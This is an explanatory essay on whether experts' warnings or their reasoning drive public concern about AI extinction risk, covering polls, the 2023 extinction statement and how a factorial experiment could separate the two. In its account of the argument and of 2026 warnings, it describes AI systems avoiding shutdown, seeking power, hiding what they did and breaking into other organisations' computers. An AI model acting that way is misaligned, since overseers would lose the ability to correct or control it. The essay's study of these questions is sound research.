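# Expert Warnings and Arguments as Causes of Public Concern about AI Risk

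## What is the difference between an expert warning and the case behind it?

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that reducing the risk that AI causes extinction should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The first two signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and who both did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most advanced systems, also signed. The statement contains no reasons for the signatories' view.

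The reasons behind an expert warning appear elsewhere, in books, talks and essays, and some people come to fear AI because they find those reasons convincing. An *expert cue* is information that experts hold or endorse a view, without their reasons for it. *Argument content* is the reasons someone offers for a claim, whether or not they are an expert.

Whether a person relies on the warning or the argument affects what should change their mind. Someone who worries because Hinton does should stop if he changes his mind, even if nothing about the machines has changed, while someone who worries because of the argument should stop if a premise fails, whatever Hinton believes. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly gave people the 2023 statement, the reasoning, both or neither, so the evidence has to come from partial tests on AI and cleaner tests on other subjects.

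### The statement and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It also grouped the notable signatories by what they are known for. They include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the GPT language models, AI professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Some signatories, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, made their names in fields other than AI. The release also notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

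In a short preamble, the Center said the statement was meant partly to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, which is close to a definition of an expert cue. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Neither gives reasons for the warning.

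The statement's brevity helped to recruit people. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explained at the time that every further claim would have given someone the organisers wanted a reason not to sign. The organisers probably could not have had both a long list of signatories and a detailed case.

The sentence also commits its signatories to less than it may seem to, because it gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% could sign it sincerely, since a 1% chance that everyone dies is worth a great deal of effort to avoid. The headline of the press release made a stronger claim, about the size of the danger, when it put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only about what deserves priority.

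### The reasoning it leaves out

The case for extinction risk comes in many versions, and a short one rests on three premises.

The first is that several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, and they may succeed. Such a system would be better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, so people could not count on outwitting it if it worked against them.

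The second premise concerns goals. Developers train a modern system by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it to score higher, rather than writing its goals in directly. The resulting system does whatever earned high scores in training, which can differ from what the developers wanted. Even a harmless goal can lead to harm, because a capable system works out intermediate steps, and gathering resources and avoiding being switched off are useful steps towards a great many goals. Hinton gave this version of the argument in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes the worry that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", with no malicious human involved.

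Third, nobody has a proven method for checking that a system's goals match ours, or for correcting a system that is more capable than its overseers and has a reason to resist. If all three premises hold, people could permanently lose control of such systems, which could lead to extinction.

ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces such warnings back to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans. Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned within the decade that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

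A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the first as it applies to current technology. In The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he calls today's language models overrated and a technological dead end. A critic of the second might reply that systems trained on human writing and feedback learn human aims well enough. A critic of the third might expect methods of correction to improve along with the systems. The short version also doesn't explain how losing control would lead to extinction.

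A person who has only the list of signatories cannot object in any of these ways. That person can only ask whether the signatories know the subject, whether they gain anything by alarming the public, and whether other experts agree with them.

### Four measures of concern

Expert warnings and arguments are both supposed to produce *concern*, which researchers measure in at least four ways. One is the *stated probability*, the percentage chance of catastrophe that a respondent reports. Another is how worried the respondent is. A third is priority, meaning whether the respondent thinks AI deserves attention alongside other problems, or where they rank it among them. A fourth is support for a policy, such as safety rules or a pause in development.

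People's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI may not match how much they worry about it or whether they support regulation. Someone may think extinction fairly likely by the end of the century but not worry, because it is far off and they can do nothing about it now. Another person may think it very unlikely and still want governments to work on it because the stakes are so high. People may also support regulation because of fraud or job losses rather than extinction.

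Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the American public, used three of the measures in one questionnaire on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared. It weighted the answers of 2,407 US adults to match the national population. Respondents read the statement, and an estimated 59% of the public agreed with it while 26% disagreed. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, and the mean was 26%. Yet 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

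The gap between 15% and 26% arises because a minority of people gave very high answers, which pulls the mean up. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would choose exactly zero. The statement "Americans put the risk at 26%" describes the view of hardly any individual American.

The format of the question matters too. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities had offered words instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of the public chose "not at all likely". Part of the difference may come from the period in question, since the April survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years. But so many people probably did not move from "not at all likely" to a double-digit probability in six weeks. More likely, people make a rough estimate when a pollster asks for a probability. Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that respondents may not firmly grasp what the percentages imply.

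These figures also show only levels of opinion, not the warning's effect, because everyone in the poll saw the statement and there was no comparison group. Many Americans were uneasy before the statement came out. In its press release, the Center cited an earlier poll in which 61% said that AI threatens humanity's future.

In more recent polls, the level of concern also depends on how it is measured, but the questions differ from those of June 2023, so the polls can't show a clean trend. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adults surveyed in August could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was picked by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. So many people agree with a statement that places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but far fewer pick AI when they choose the likely causes themselves. The Argument,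 an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter called extinction from AI likely, but 6% placed AI among their top two issues.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest recent figures. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them "very" concerned, and that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The 73% needs careful interpretation because someone asked "how concerned are you that this could happen?" may answer based on how likely the event seems or how terrible it would be. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

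Whether concern has grown also depends on the question. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans for years whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Concern about AI ending humanity has grown, but only among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

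### What experts report as a group

The people who sign a warning are not a representative sample of their profession. The best-known source on the profession's views is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. When researchers were asked for the chance that future AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When the question specified that people fail to control the AI, the median was 10%. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Researchers' answers apparently vary with the wording much as the public's do.

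The researchers' median is a third of the public's median in the June 2023 poll. The contrast is sharper because the public was asked about a narrower outcome (extinction only) and a fixed deadline.

Later work does not replace that survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 experts, who answered over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But catastrophe meant such things as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial disaster that killed nobody could qualify. For extinction, the paper cites an earlier forecasting tournament, in which the estimate was roughly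 3% for this century.

"Experts are worried about AI" can mean that the most famous scientists in the field want the risk of extinction treated as a global priority, or that half of AI researchers put the chance at 5% or less. Both are true, and they are compatible because a 5% chance of extinction would be an excellent reason to make it a priority. But they may well move a listener's concern in different directions, especially if the listener had put the chance at 15%. Famous signatories are not necessarily trusted, either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom were among the statement's best-known signatories.

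### Warnings since 2023

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in AI research two years earlier, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people at nearly everything. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing such systems until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Decoder counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The statement lists feared outcomes, from economic upheaval and loss of control to extinction, and describes a race between companies. It gives more detail than the 2023 sentence but doesn't explain why control would fail.

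On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. He was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned over the company's conduct. According to the BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might kill everyone. His warning was therefore almost purely an expert cue, with a figure attached. Hinton then told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

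Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected the technology to advance gradually and turn out to be manageable, published a different kind of warning that week. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) gives its reasons along with its conclusion. Christiano argues that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then yield more and better automated researchers, and this loop could produce superintelligence within months. Developers also train their systems to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate those systems to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest that this danger is more than theoretical. The statement puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these figures as expressing a subjective belief,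 not the output of a model.

Few people will have read the warning in that form. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), a two-paragraph news item, presents Christiano and Hinton as backing Hubinger. It quotes Christiano's fear of losing control "in the very near term" and the line "Most people could die". It leaves out the automated research and the training for reward. It also leaves out the condition Christiano attached to that line, which was that developers build superintelligence without better safeguards and lose control of it. Semafor's readers therefore got an expert cue without the argument that Christiano gave in the original.

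ABC News reports that in July both OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. By the time Quinnipiac published its 73% figure, Americans could have been concerned because of who gave the warnings, the reasons behind them or the break-ins, and a poll cannot show how much of that figure each accounts for.

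## How can an experiment tell the two influences apart?

A poll can't separate the two influences because people choose what they read. Someone who follows AI news closely has probably come across both Hinton's name and his reasons, and may have started following the news because they were already worried. In an experiment, researchers assign the texts at random. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average in politics, temperament and what they have already heard, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards comes from the texts.

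### Four groups and a formula

The ideal experiment has four groups. One reads nothing about the risk. Another reads an expert cue, such as the 2023 statement with the names of its best-known signatories. A third reads the reasons for expecting extinction, with no mention of who believes them, and the fourth reads both. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how likely AI is, in percent, to cause human extinction by 2100. This is a *factorial experiment*, meaning that researchers randomise two things independently, so every combination occurs.

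A short formula describes the results:

Y = b0 + b1·Cue + b2·Argument + b3·(Cue × Argument)

Y is a group's mean answer. Cue equals 1 if the group saw the expert cue and 0 if it didn't, and Argument works the same way. b0 is the mean of the group that saw neither, b1 is the effect of the cue on people who have not read the argument, and b2 is the effect of the argument on people who have not seen the cue. The last term is 0 for every group except the one that saw both. Its coefficient, b3, is the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one influence changes when the other is present.

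Suppose the four groups gave these mean answers (the numbers are invented):

| | No argument | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| **No cue** | 20% | 24% |
| **Cue** | 23% | 25% |

Then b0 is 20, b1 is 23 − 20 = 3 and b2 is 24 − 20 = 4. If the two effects added up, the group that read both would average 27%. It averages 25%, so b3 is −2. The cue adds three points for people who have read no argument but only one point (25 − 24) for people who have. The argument adds four points without the cue and two with it.

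A negative b3 suggests that the two influences overlap. People who learn that experts are worried may assume that the experts have good reasons, so reading those reasons adds less to their concern. If b3 is zero, each influence has the same effect whether or not the other is present. A positive b3 would mean that they reinforce each other, perhaps because people take such a strange argument seriously only once they know that Hinton does. Theories of deference differ in which of these results they predict.

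b3 can also be negative because the scale stops at 100%. If the cue alone and the argument alone each raised the mean answer from 60% to 80%, b3 would be zero only if the mean among people who read both were 100%, and that would require all of them to answer 100%.

b1 is the effect of the cue on people who haven't read the argument, but it is easily misread as the effect of the cue in general. A reader commenting on *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, described a hospital study that made this mistake. In its model, leadership had an effect of about +1 on how much staff learned from safety incidents, and the interaction between leadership and large hospitals was about −1. Leadership therefore seemed to matter only in small hospitals, but the study's conclusion was that it mattered everywhere and more in small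 ones.

Researchers often leave b3 out. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, looked at 27 factorial experiments in five top economics journals and found that 19 had ignored interactions. In the invented example, a model without b3 would estimate the cue's effect at two points, the average of a three-point effect in one group and a one-point effect in the other.

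### How many people it takes

People's answers to questions about extinction vary widely, which makes small effects hard to detect. If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, which is plausible when many people answer 1% and a few answer 80%, the difference between two group means has a chance error, called the standard error, of 25 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group.

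Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the original post on Gelman's blog, shows that this requires a true effect 2.8 times as large as the standard error. To detect three points, the standard error must therefore be no more than 3 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.07 points. How many people that takes depends on which three-point effect the researchers want to detect:

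- **The cue's average effect**, over people with and without the argument, compares one half of the sample with the other. Each half contains two groups, so the standard error is 25/√n, and n must be about 540 per group.
- **The cue's effect without the argument (b1)** uses only two of the four groups. The standard error is 25 × √(2/n), and n must be about 1,090 per group.
- **The interaction (b3)** combines four means, each with its own error. The standard error is 50/√n, and n must be about 2,180 per group, or roughly 8,700 people in all.

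Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, it takes sixteen times as many. In the invented example b3 is −2, so the experiment would need 4,900 people per group, or 19,600 in total. For comparison, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people across the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

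A survey of 1,000 people, a respectable size, would put 250 in each group and give b3 a standard error of about 3.2 points. An estimate would be significant only if it were more than 6.2 points from zero. The researchers would get a significant result about one time in ten. Because the true value is −2, every significant result would exaggerate the size of the interaction at least threefold, and about one in twenty of them would have the wrong sign. This is reason enough to be suspicious of a small study that reports a large interaction between experts and arguments.

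A small study can also mislead when it finds no interaction. Suppose the cue has a significant effect on people who haven't read the argument but not on people who have. Researchers have to test the difference between the two effects before concluding that the argument made the cue redundant, because the effects may hardly differ even if one falls just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists drawing this conclusion without that test as a common bad inference.

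Some studies of AI risk are much smaller than 1,000 people per comparison. The main poll in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, by the research group AI Impacts, divided its respondents among eleven texts, with about 45 people for each. With one answer per person, a poll with groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. AI Impacts could detect smaller differences because it asked everyone for a probability both before and after reading. If people's two answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second, so researchers need only 36% as many people. Even with that adjustment, the invented example would require almost 1,800 people in each of the four groups.

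Dropping the group that reads both texts also reduces the number of participants needed. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving that group empty when researchers care mainly about the separate effects, because all participants then help to estimate b1 and b2. But the experiment then can't estimate b3, so it can't show whether people who have understood the case for AI risk still care how many experts accept it.

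Even with a large sample, the mean doesn't show how a change was spread across people. A three-point rise could mean that everybody became slightly more worried, or that 6% of people raised their answers by 50 points and nobody else changed theirs. Researchers should report the whole spread of answers as well as the mean.

### What blurs the contrast

Even a very large experiment can fail to separate the two influences if the texts differ in more than the one thing the researchers meant to vary. An argument is also evidence that somebody believes it. A person who reads three careful paragraphs on why a machine might resist being switched off will guess that an intelligent person wrote them and that the researchers thought them worth showing. People who see only the names of worried scientists may fill in reasons from films and half-remembered articles. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*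 (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes the general problem that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about others. For example, people who are told that an imaginary country is a democracy also change their minds about where it is. In the four-group experiment, these inferences tend to push b3 below zero, because people who read both texts get some of the same information twice.

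The warning also makes a factual claim, so it isn't purely a cue. Some people may never have considered that AI could cause extinction, and the idea would be new to them whoever put it forward. Researchers could check for this by showing another group the same sentence without the signatories.

A warning that includes a figure also introduces *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Someone who would have put the risk at 30% might give a lower number after reading that experts say 5%, even though the warning was meant to alarm. Researchers can leave the figure out, or show the comparison group the same figure in an unrelated context.

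Real articles make the two influences even harder to separate because they usually quote experts while explaining the reasons. For Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave each participating reader of the blog one of several essays, with the authors' names removed so that people would judge the content. But one essay was originally titled *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*, after a computer scientist and a philosopher, and a reader complained that it felt too much like an argument from authority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey with a similar difficulty. Each of the 111 AI experts surveyed received one of four readings, one of which attached a famous expert's name to the argument. The news items that Hoes and Gilardi used are also hard to classify because a headline and its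 opening lines can report a danger, the person who warned of it, or both.

Differences in length and tone also affect the comparison. An expert cue fits in a sentence that nearly everyone will read, while an argument may take pages. In the Slate Star Codex experiment, only 70% of participants said they finished their essay, even though they were regular readers of a blog known for long posts. If 30% of a group skip the argument and it has no effect on them, a measured effect of four points implies an effect of 5.7 points among those who read it.

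Longer texts can also be more frightening. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes an experiment by the website Clearer Thinking. Some people saw short definitions of 16 concerns about AI, and others saw the definitions plus explanations. The explanation of superintelligence contains an argument about goals and subgoals, but it also raises the prospect of "the end of all life on earth". If it had increased concern, either the argument or the frightening prospect could have been responsible. A fair comparison would match the texts for length and for how alarming people find them.

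Respondents may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. To test this, Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the experimenters intended. The effects didn't change. That is reassuring about anonymous online surveys, but less so about Slate Star Codex, where the participants knew and mostly liked the man asking the questions. Alexander gave only half of them a questionnaire beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier answer to raise, and both halves responded in the same way. But a commenter pointed out that this wouldn't catch people who agreed with an essay out of politeness, and wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result.

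Designs without a comparison group are weaker than any of these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That rise is probably too large to explain by people simply reconsidering their first answers. Still, the audience had chosen to come and could tell from the book's title which answers were expected. The event also presented speakers and reasons together, so even a study with a proper comparison group would have measured only their combined effect, which corresponds to the step from 20% to 25% in the invented example.

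Asking people only once and having them report their own change is a worse method. In a pilot study of 100 people by Noah C. Wilson, 79% said that about three minutes of educational material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how their attitude has changed often report the attitude itself, so some of the 79% may already have been concerned. Graham and Coppock got much less biased answers when they asked people what they would have thought without the information.

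### Placebos and stronger arguments

Researchers can address several of these problems with a *placebo argument*, a text that they present as an argument for the claim but that gives it no real support. The AI Impacts poll introduced all eleven of its texts as arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but one argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People who read it learned that somebody thought there was an argument, and they spent time on a text about AI, but they got no reason to expect extinction. Subtracting their change from the change among people who read a genuine argument comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasons.

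The placebo in the Slate Star Codex experiment was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. It controlled for reading something long and thoughtful but not for being told that AI is dangerous. Participants could in principle have recognized it as the placebo, although Alexander received comments from people who were puzzled about what it had to do with AI.

An expert cue can also have a placebo, in which the same scientists endorse something harmless, such as the use of AI in weather forecasting. Since this endorsement contains no warning, any effect on concern would come from seeing famous names next to the word "AI".

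Researchers can learn more by varying the strength of the argument. They might write a good version, make a bad one, perhaps by removing a step that the conclusion depends on, and have other people check that the difference is noticeable. If respondents weigh reasons, the good version should move them more than the bad one, and the bad one more than the placebo. If all three have the same effect, people are responding to the presence of an argument, not its content. Researchers could vary the cue in the same way, from one unknown researcher to Hinton to a majority of the field. This could show whether a cue matters less as the argument gets better, though each extra version needs hundreds or thousands more people.

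### Why the relative weight is not a constant

Such an experiment can't show that expert opinion accounts for, say, 40% of concern and arguments for 60%, because the shares depend on which influence is counted first. In the invented example, the cue and the argument together raise the mean by five points. The cue adds three of those points (60%) if it is counted first, but only one (20%) if it is counted second. Averaging the two orders gives 40%, but that is a convention for splitting the overlap, and no fact about the respondents makes it the right one.

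The relative effect of expert warnings and arguments also depends on the texts used. A statement from Hinton, Bengio and a thousand colleagues might easily raise concern more than a muddled argument would, and a well-made argument might raise it more than a quotation from a little-known expert. Neither result would show that people in general defer to experts or follow arguments.

Results on other topics, such as climate change, don't transfer directly to AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. A message that most climate scientists agree could therefore influence people more than the same message about AI scientists.

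People's earlier exposure to the warnings and arguments matters at least as much. Even the group that reads nothing in the experiment will have seen the news, and after the warnings of September 2026 many Americans in it will know that prominent scientists fear extinction. Fewer will know why, since short news items often leave out the reasoning. For people who know the warning but not the reasoning, b1 measures the effect of hearing the warning again, while b2 may measure the effect of hearing the argument for the first time. A small b1 in 2026 could mean that Americans ignore AI experts, or that expert warnings had already raised their concern in 2023. Researchers can ask about earlier exposure, preferably in a separate survey beforehand so that the question doesn't reveal the experiment's purpose. They can also look for people who have heard less, but such people will differ from the rest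 of the public in other ways.

### The missing experiment

Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the web found no finished or planned four-group test of an AI extinction warning. One may still exist, because the searches didn't cover news reports and included only a brief check for registered study plans, which researchers file before they collect data.

The AI Impacts poll comes closest. One of its texts reported expert opinion, nine gave other arguments and one was the placebo, so it contains three of the four groups. But each person read only one text, so b3 can't be estimated from the poll. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) covers two experiments with messages about scientific consensus, but these concerned support for beneficial AI, not the risk of extinction. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601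 Americans AI-written messages under different authorship labels. This tests the effect of a source when the argument stays the same, but the messages weren't about extinction either.

The two Rethink Priorities polls of 2023 can't substitute for an experiment, because respondents weren't randomly assigned to answer before or after the extinction statement appeared.

| Study | Neither | Expert cue only | Argument only | Both |
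|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Yes, unrelated essay | No | Yes, four essays without author names | No |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Everyone | No | No | No |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | No | Everyone read the statement | No | No |
| AI Impacts | Yes, music placebo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes, no headlines | Not separated | Not separated | Risk headlines may mix the two |
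| Travis M. | Yes, short definitions | No | Yes, definitions plus explanations | No |
| Gallegos and colleagues (not about extinction) | No | No | Same messages throughout | Authorship label varied |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | No | No | Everyone, before and after |

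## What does an expert warning do when no reasons are given?

Nobody seems to have run the four-group experiment, but researchers have tested warnings that come with little or no reasoning. The evidence on AI consists of one set of experiments with news headlines and two polls that happened to be taken one before and one after the 2023 extinction statement. Climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food have far more evidence, including dozens of experiments with a *consensus message*, an expert cue that states how many experts agree.

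### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran their three experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with Americans and Britons. Participants in the main treatment groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

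People who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The June experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31, only about 3% of the range. That last result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, since with so many tests a few will look positive by luck. The headlines probably did raise concern, but the size of the rise depends a good deal on the answer scale.

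It is also unclear what kind of concern rose. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a person can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. For existential risks, though, the effect they report in the main text is on capability, so it does not show that headlines raise people's stated probability of extinction.

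Part of the rise may have been general unease about AI. In February the catastrophe headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds of the effect on existential harms. In June this increase was 0.12 points and not significant after correction. If a story about human extinction makes someone more worried about biased hiring software, it has probably changed their feelings about AI in general as well as their view of one danger.

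Participants in the June experiment rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, as one would expect. But they rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate harms and of benefits. It's hard to believe that people who had pictured everybody dying would score it the same as misinformation. Perhaps they gave high scores to everything, or perhaps the existential items didn't make them think of extinction.

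The headlines are the main difficulty in separating the effect of experts from the effect of arguments. Hoes and Gilardi chose them by subject, and their article doesn't report how many name or quote an expert. Headlines this short leave little room for reasons, so the experiments come closer to testing a warning without reasons than an argument, but the effect may not have come from anyone's authority.

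### Before and after the extinction statement

The two polls by Rethink Priorities offer a rough natural test of the 2023 statement, because one took place in mid-April and the other in early June, three days after the Center for AI Safety published it. In both polls, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The estimated share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April to 68% in June.

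Rethink Priorities also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, counting ties as half. The estimate was 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. The range of uncertainty included both no meaningful change and a slight fall in worry.

This comparison can't isolate the statement's effect. Other AI news came out in the six weeks between the polls, and some of it may have alarmed people while some reassured them. The April poll wasn't a clean baseline either, because an open letter calling for a pause in AI research had already appeared, and respondents read in the questionnaire that some technology leaders had signed it. In June, everybody was shown the extinction statement in the questionnaire, so their answers could reflect news coverage of the statement, reading it in the survey, or neither. The question was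 also about the negative effects of AI in general, not about extinction.

The polls do count against the idea that warnings from famous scientists make the public anxious within days. An effect that large would probably have shown up in the polling, unless something else cancelled it.

The April poll also provides some evidence on whether the number of signatories matters. Support for a pause was 51% when Rethink Priorities mentioned "some" technology leaders in favour and others against. YouGov had found 58% to 61% across three wordings, one of which gave the number of signatories as more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. It may, but YouGov's wordings, including one that mentioned opposition, gave results within three points of each other, and the two pollsters used different samples.

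### From agreement to concern

The main theory of how consensus messages work is the *gateway belief model*, which researchers developed for climate change. Suppose a woman reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. She had guessed 85%, so she raises her estimate. Because she thinks scientists generally know their subject, she also becomes more confident that humans are the cause. This makes her worry more, and her belief and worry together make her more willing to support government action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because, according to the model, the message changes it first and affects everything else through it.

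The same steps would apply to AI, and a person could go through them without knowing why the experts are afraid. They would read that leading scientists fear extinction, conclude that more experts are worried than they had thought, raise their own estimate of the danger, worry more, and come to support safety rules.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest international test of such a message, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They randomly assigned 10,527 people recruited online to read the 97% message, a longer version of it, or a control message. Beforehand, participants estimated on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed.

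The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. For answers that follow a bell curve, *d* can be turned into the measure that Rethink Priorities used, the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. The effects of the 97% message were:

| Outcome | *d* | Chance that a message reader scores higher than a control reader |
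|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect shrinks at almost every step, and the evidence for it also weakens. Većkalov and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Their data were 468 times more probable if the message strengthened belief in human causation than if it had no effect. For worry the figure was only 5, and for policy support the data were slightly more probable if the message had no effect.

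The gateway model predicts this kind of shrinkage because effects multiply along a chain. In a single-chain version of the model with invented numbers, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations, a one-standard-deviation rise in belief raises worry by 0.5, and a one-standard-deviation rise in worry raises policy support by 0.4. A message that raises perceived agreement by 0.47 then raises belief by 0.47 × 0.2 = 0.094, worry by 0.047 and policy support by 0.019. These results are very close to the measured effects.

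So finding no clear effect on policy doesn't refute the model. With about 3,500 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 or more. To detect an effect of 0.02 just as reliably, it would have needed about 39,000 people per group. An effect that small may or may not be worth having, but the researchers point out that a one-sentence message is cheap to show to millions of people.

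The large effect on perceived agreement also needs some discounting. If a survey tells people that 97% of scientists agree and then asks them what percentage agree, many will repeat the number. Some of the 0.47 may therefore reflect memory or anchoring rather than a change in what people believe about scientists' agreement.

The longer version of the message is the closest thing in the climate research to a warning about AI. Besides the 97% figure, it said that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, which, like the extinction statement, is a judgement about how serious a problem is. People who read it came to think that more experts saw a crisis (*d* = 0.23), but they were no more worried, no more convinced that there was a crisis and no more supportive of action than people who had read the 97% figure alone. One explanation is that participants had already guessed about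 84%, so the 88% figure added little to what they knew. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, because even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message.

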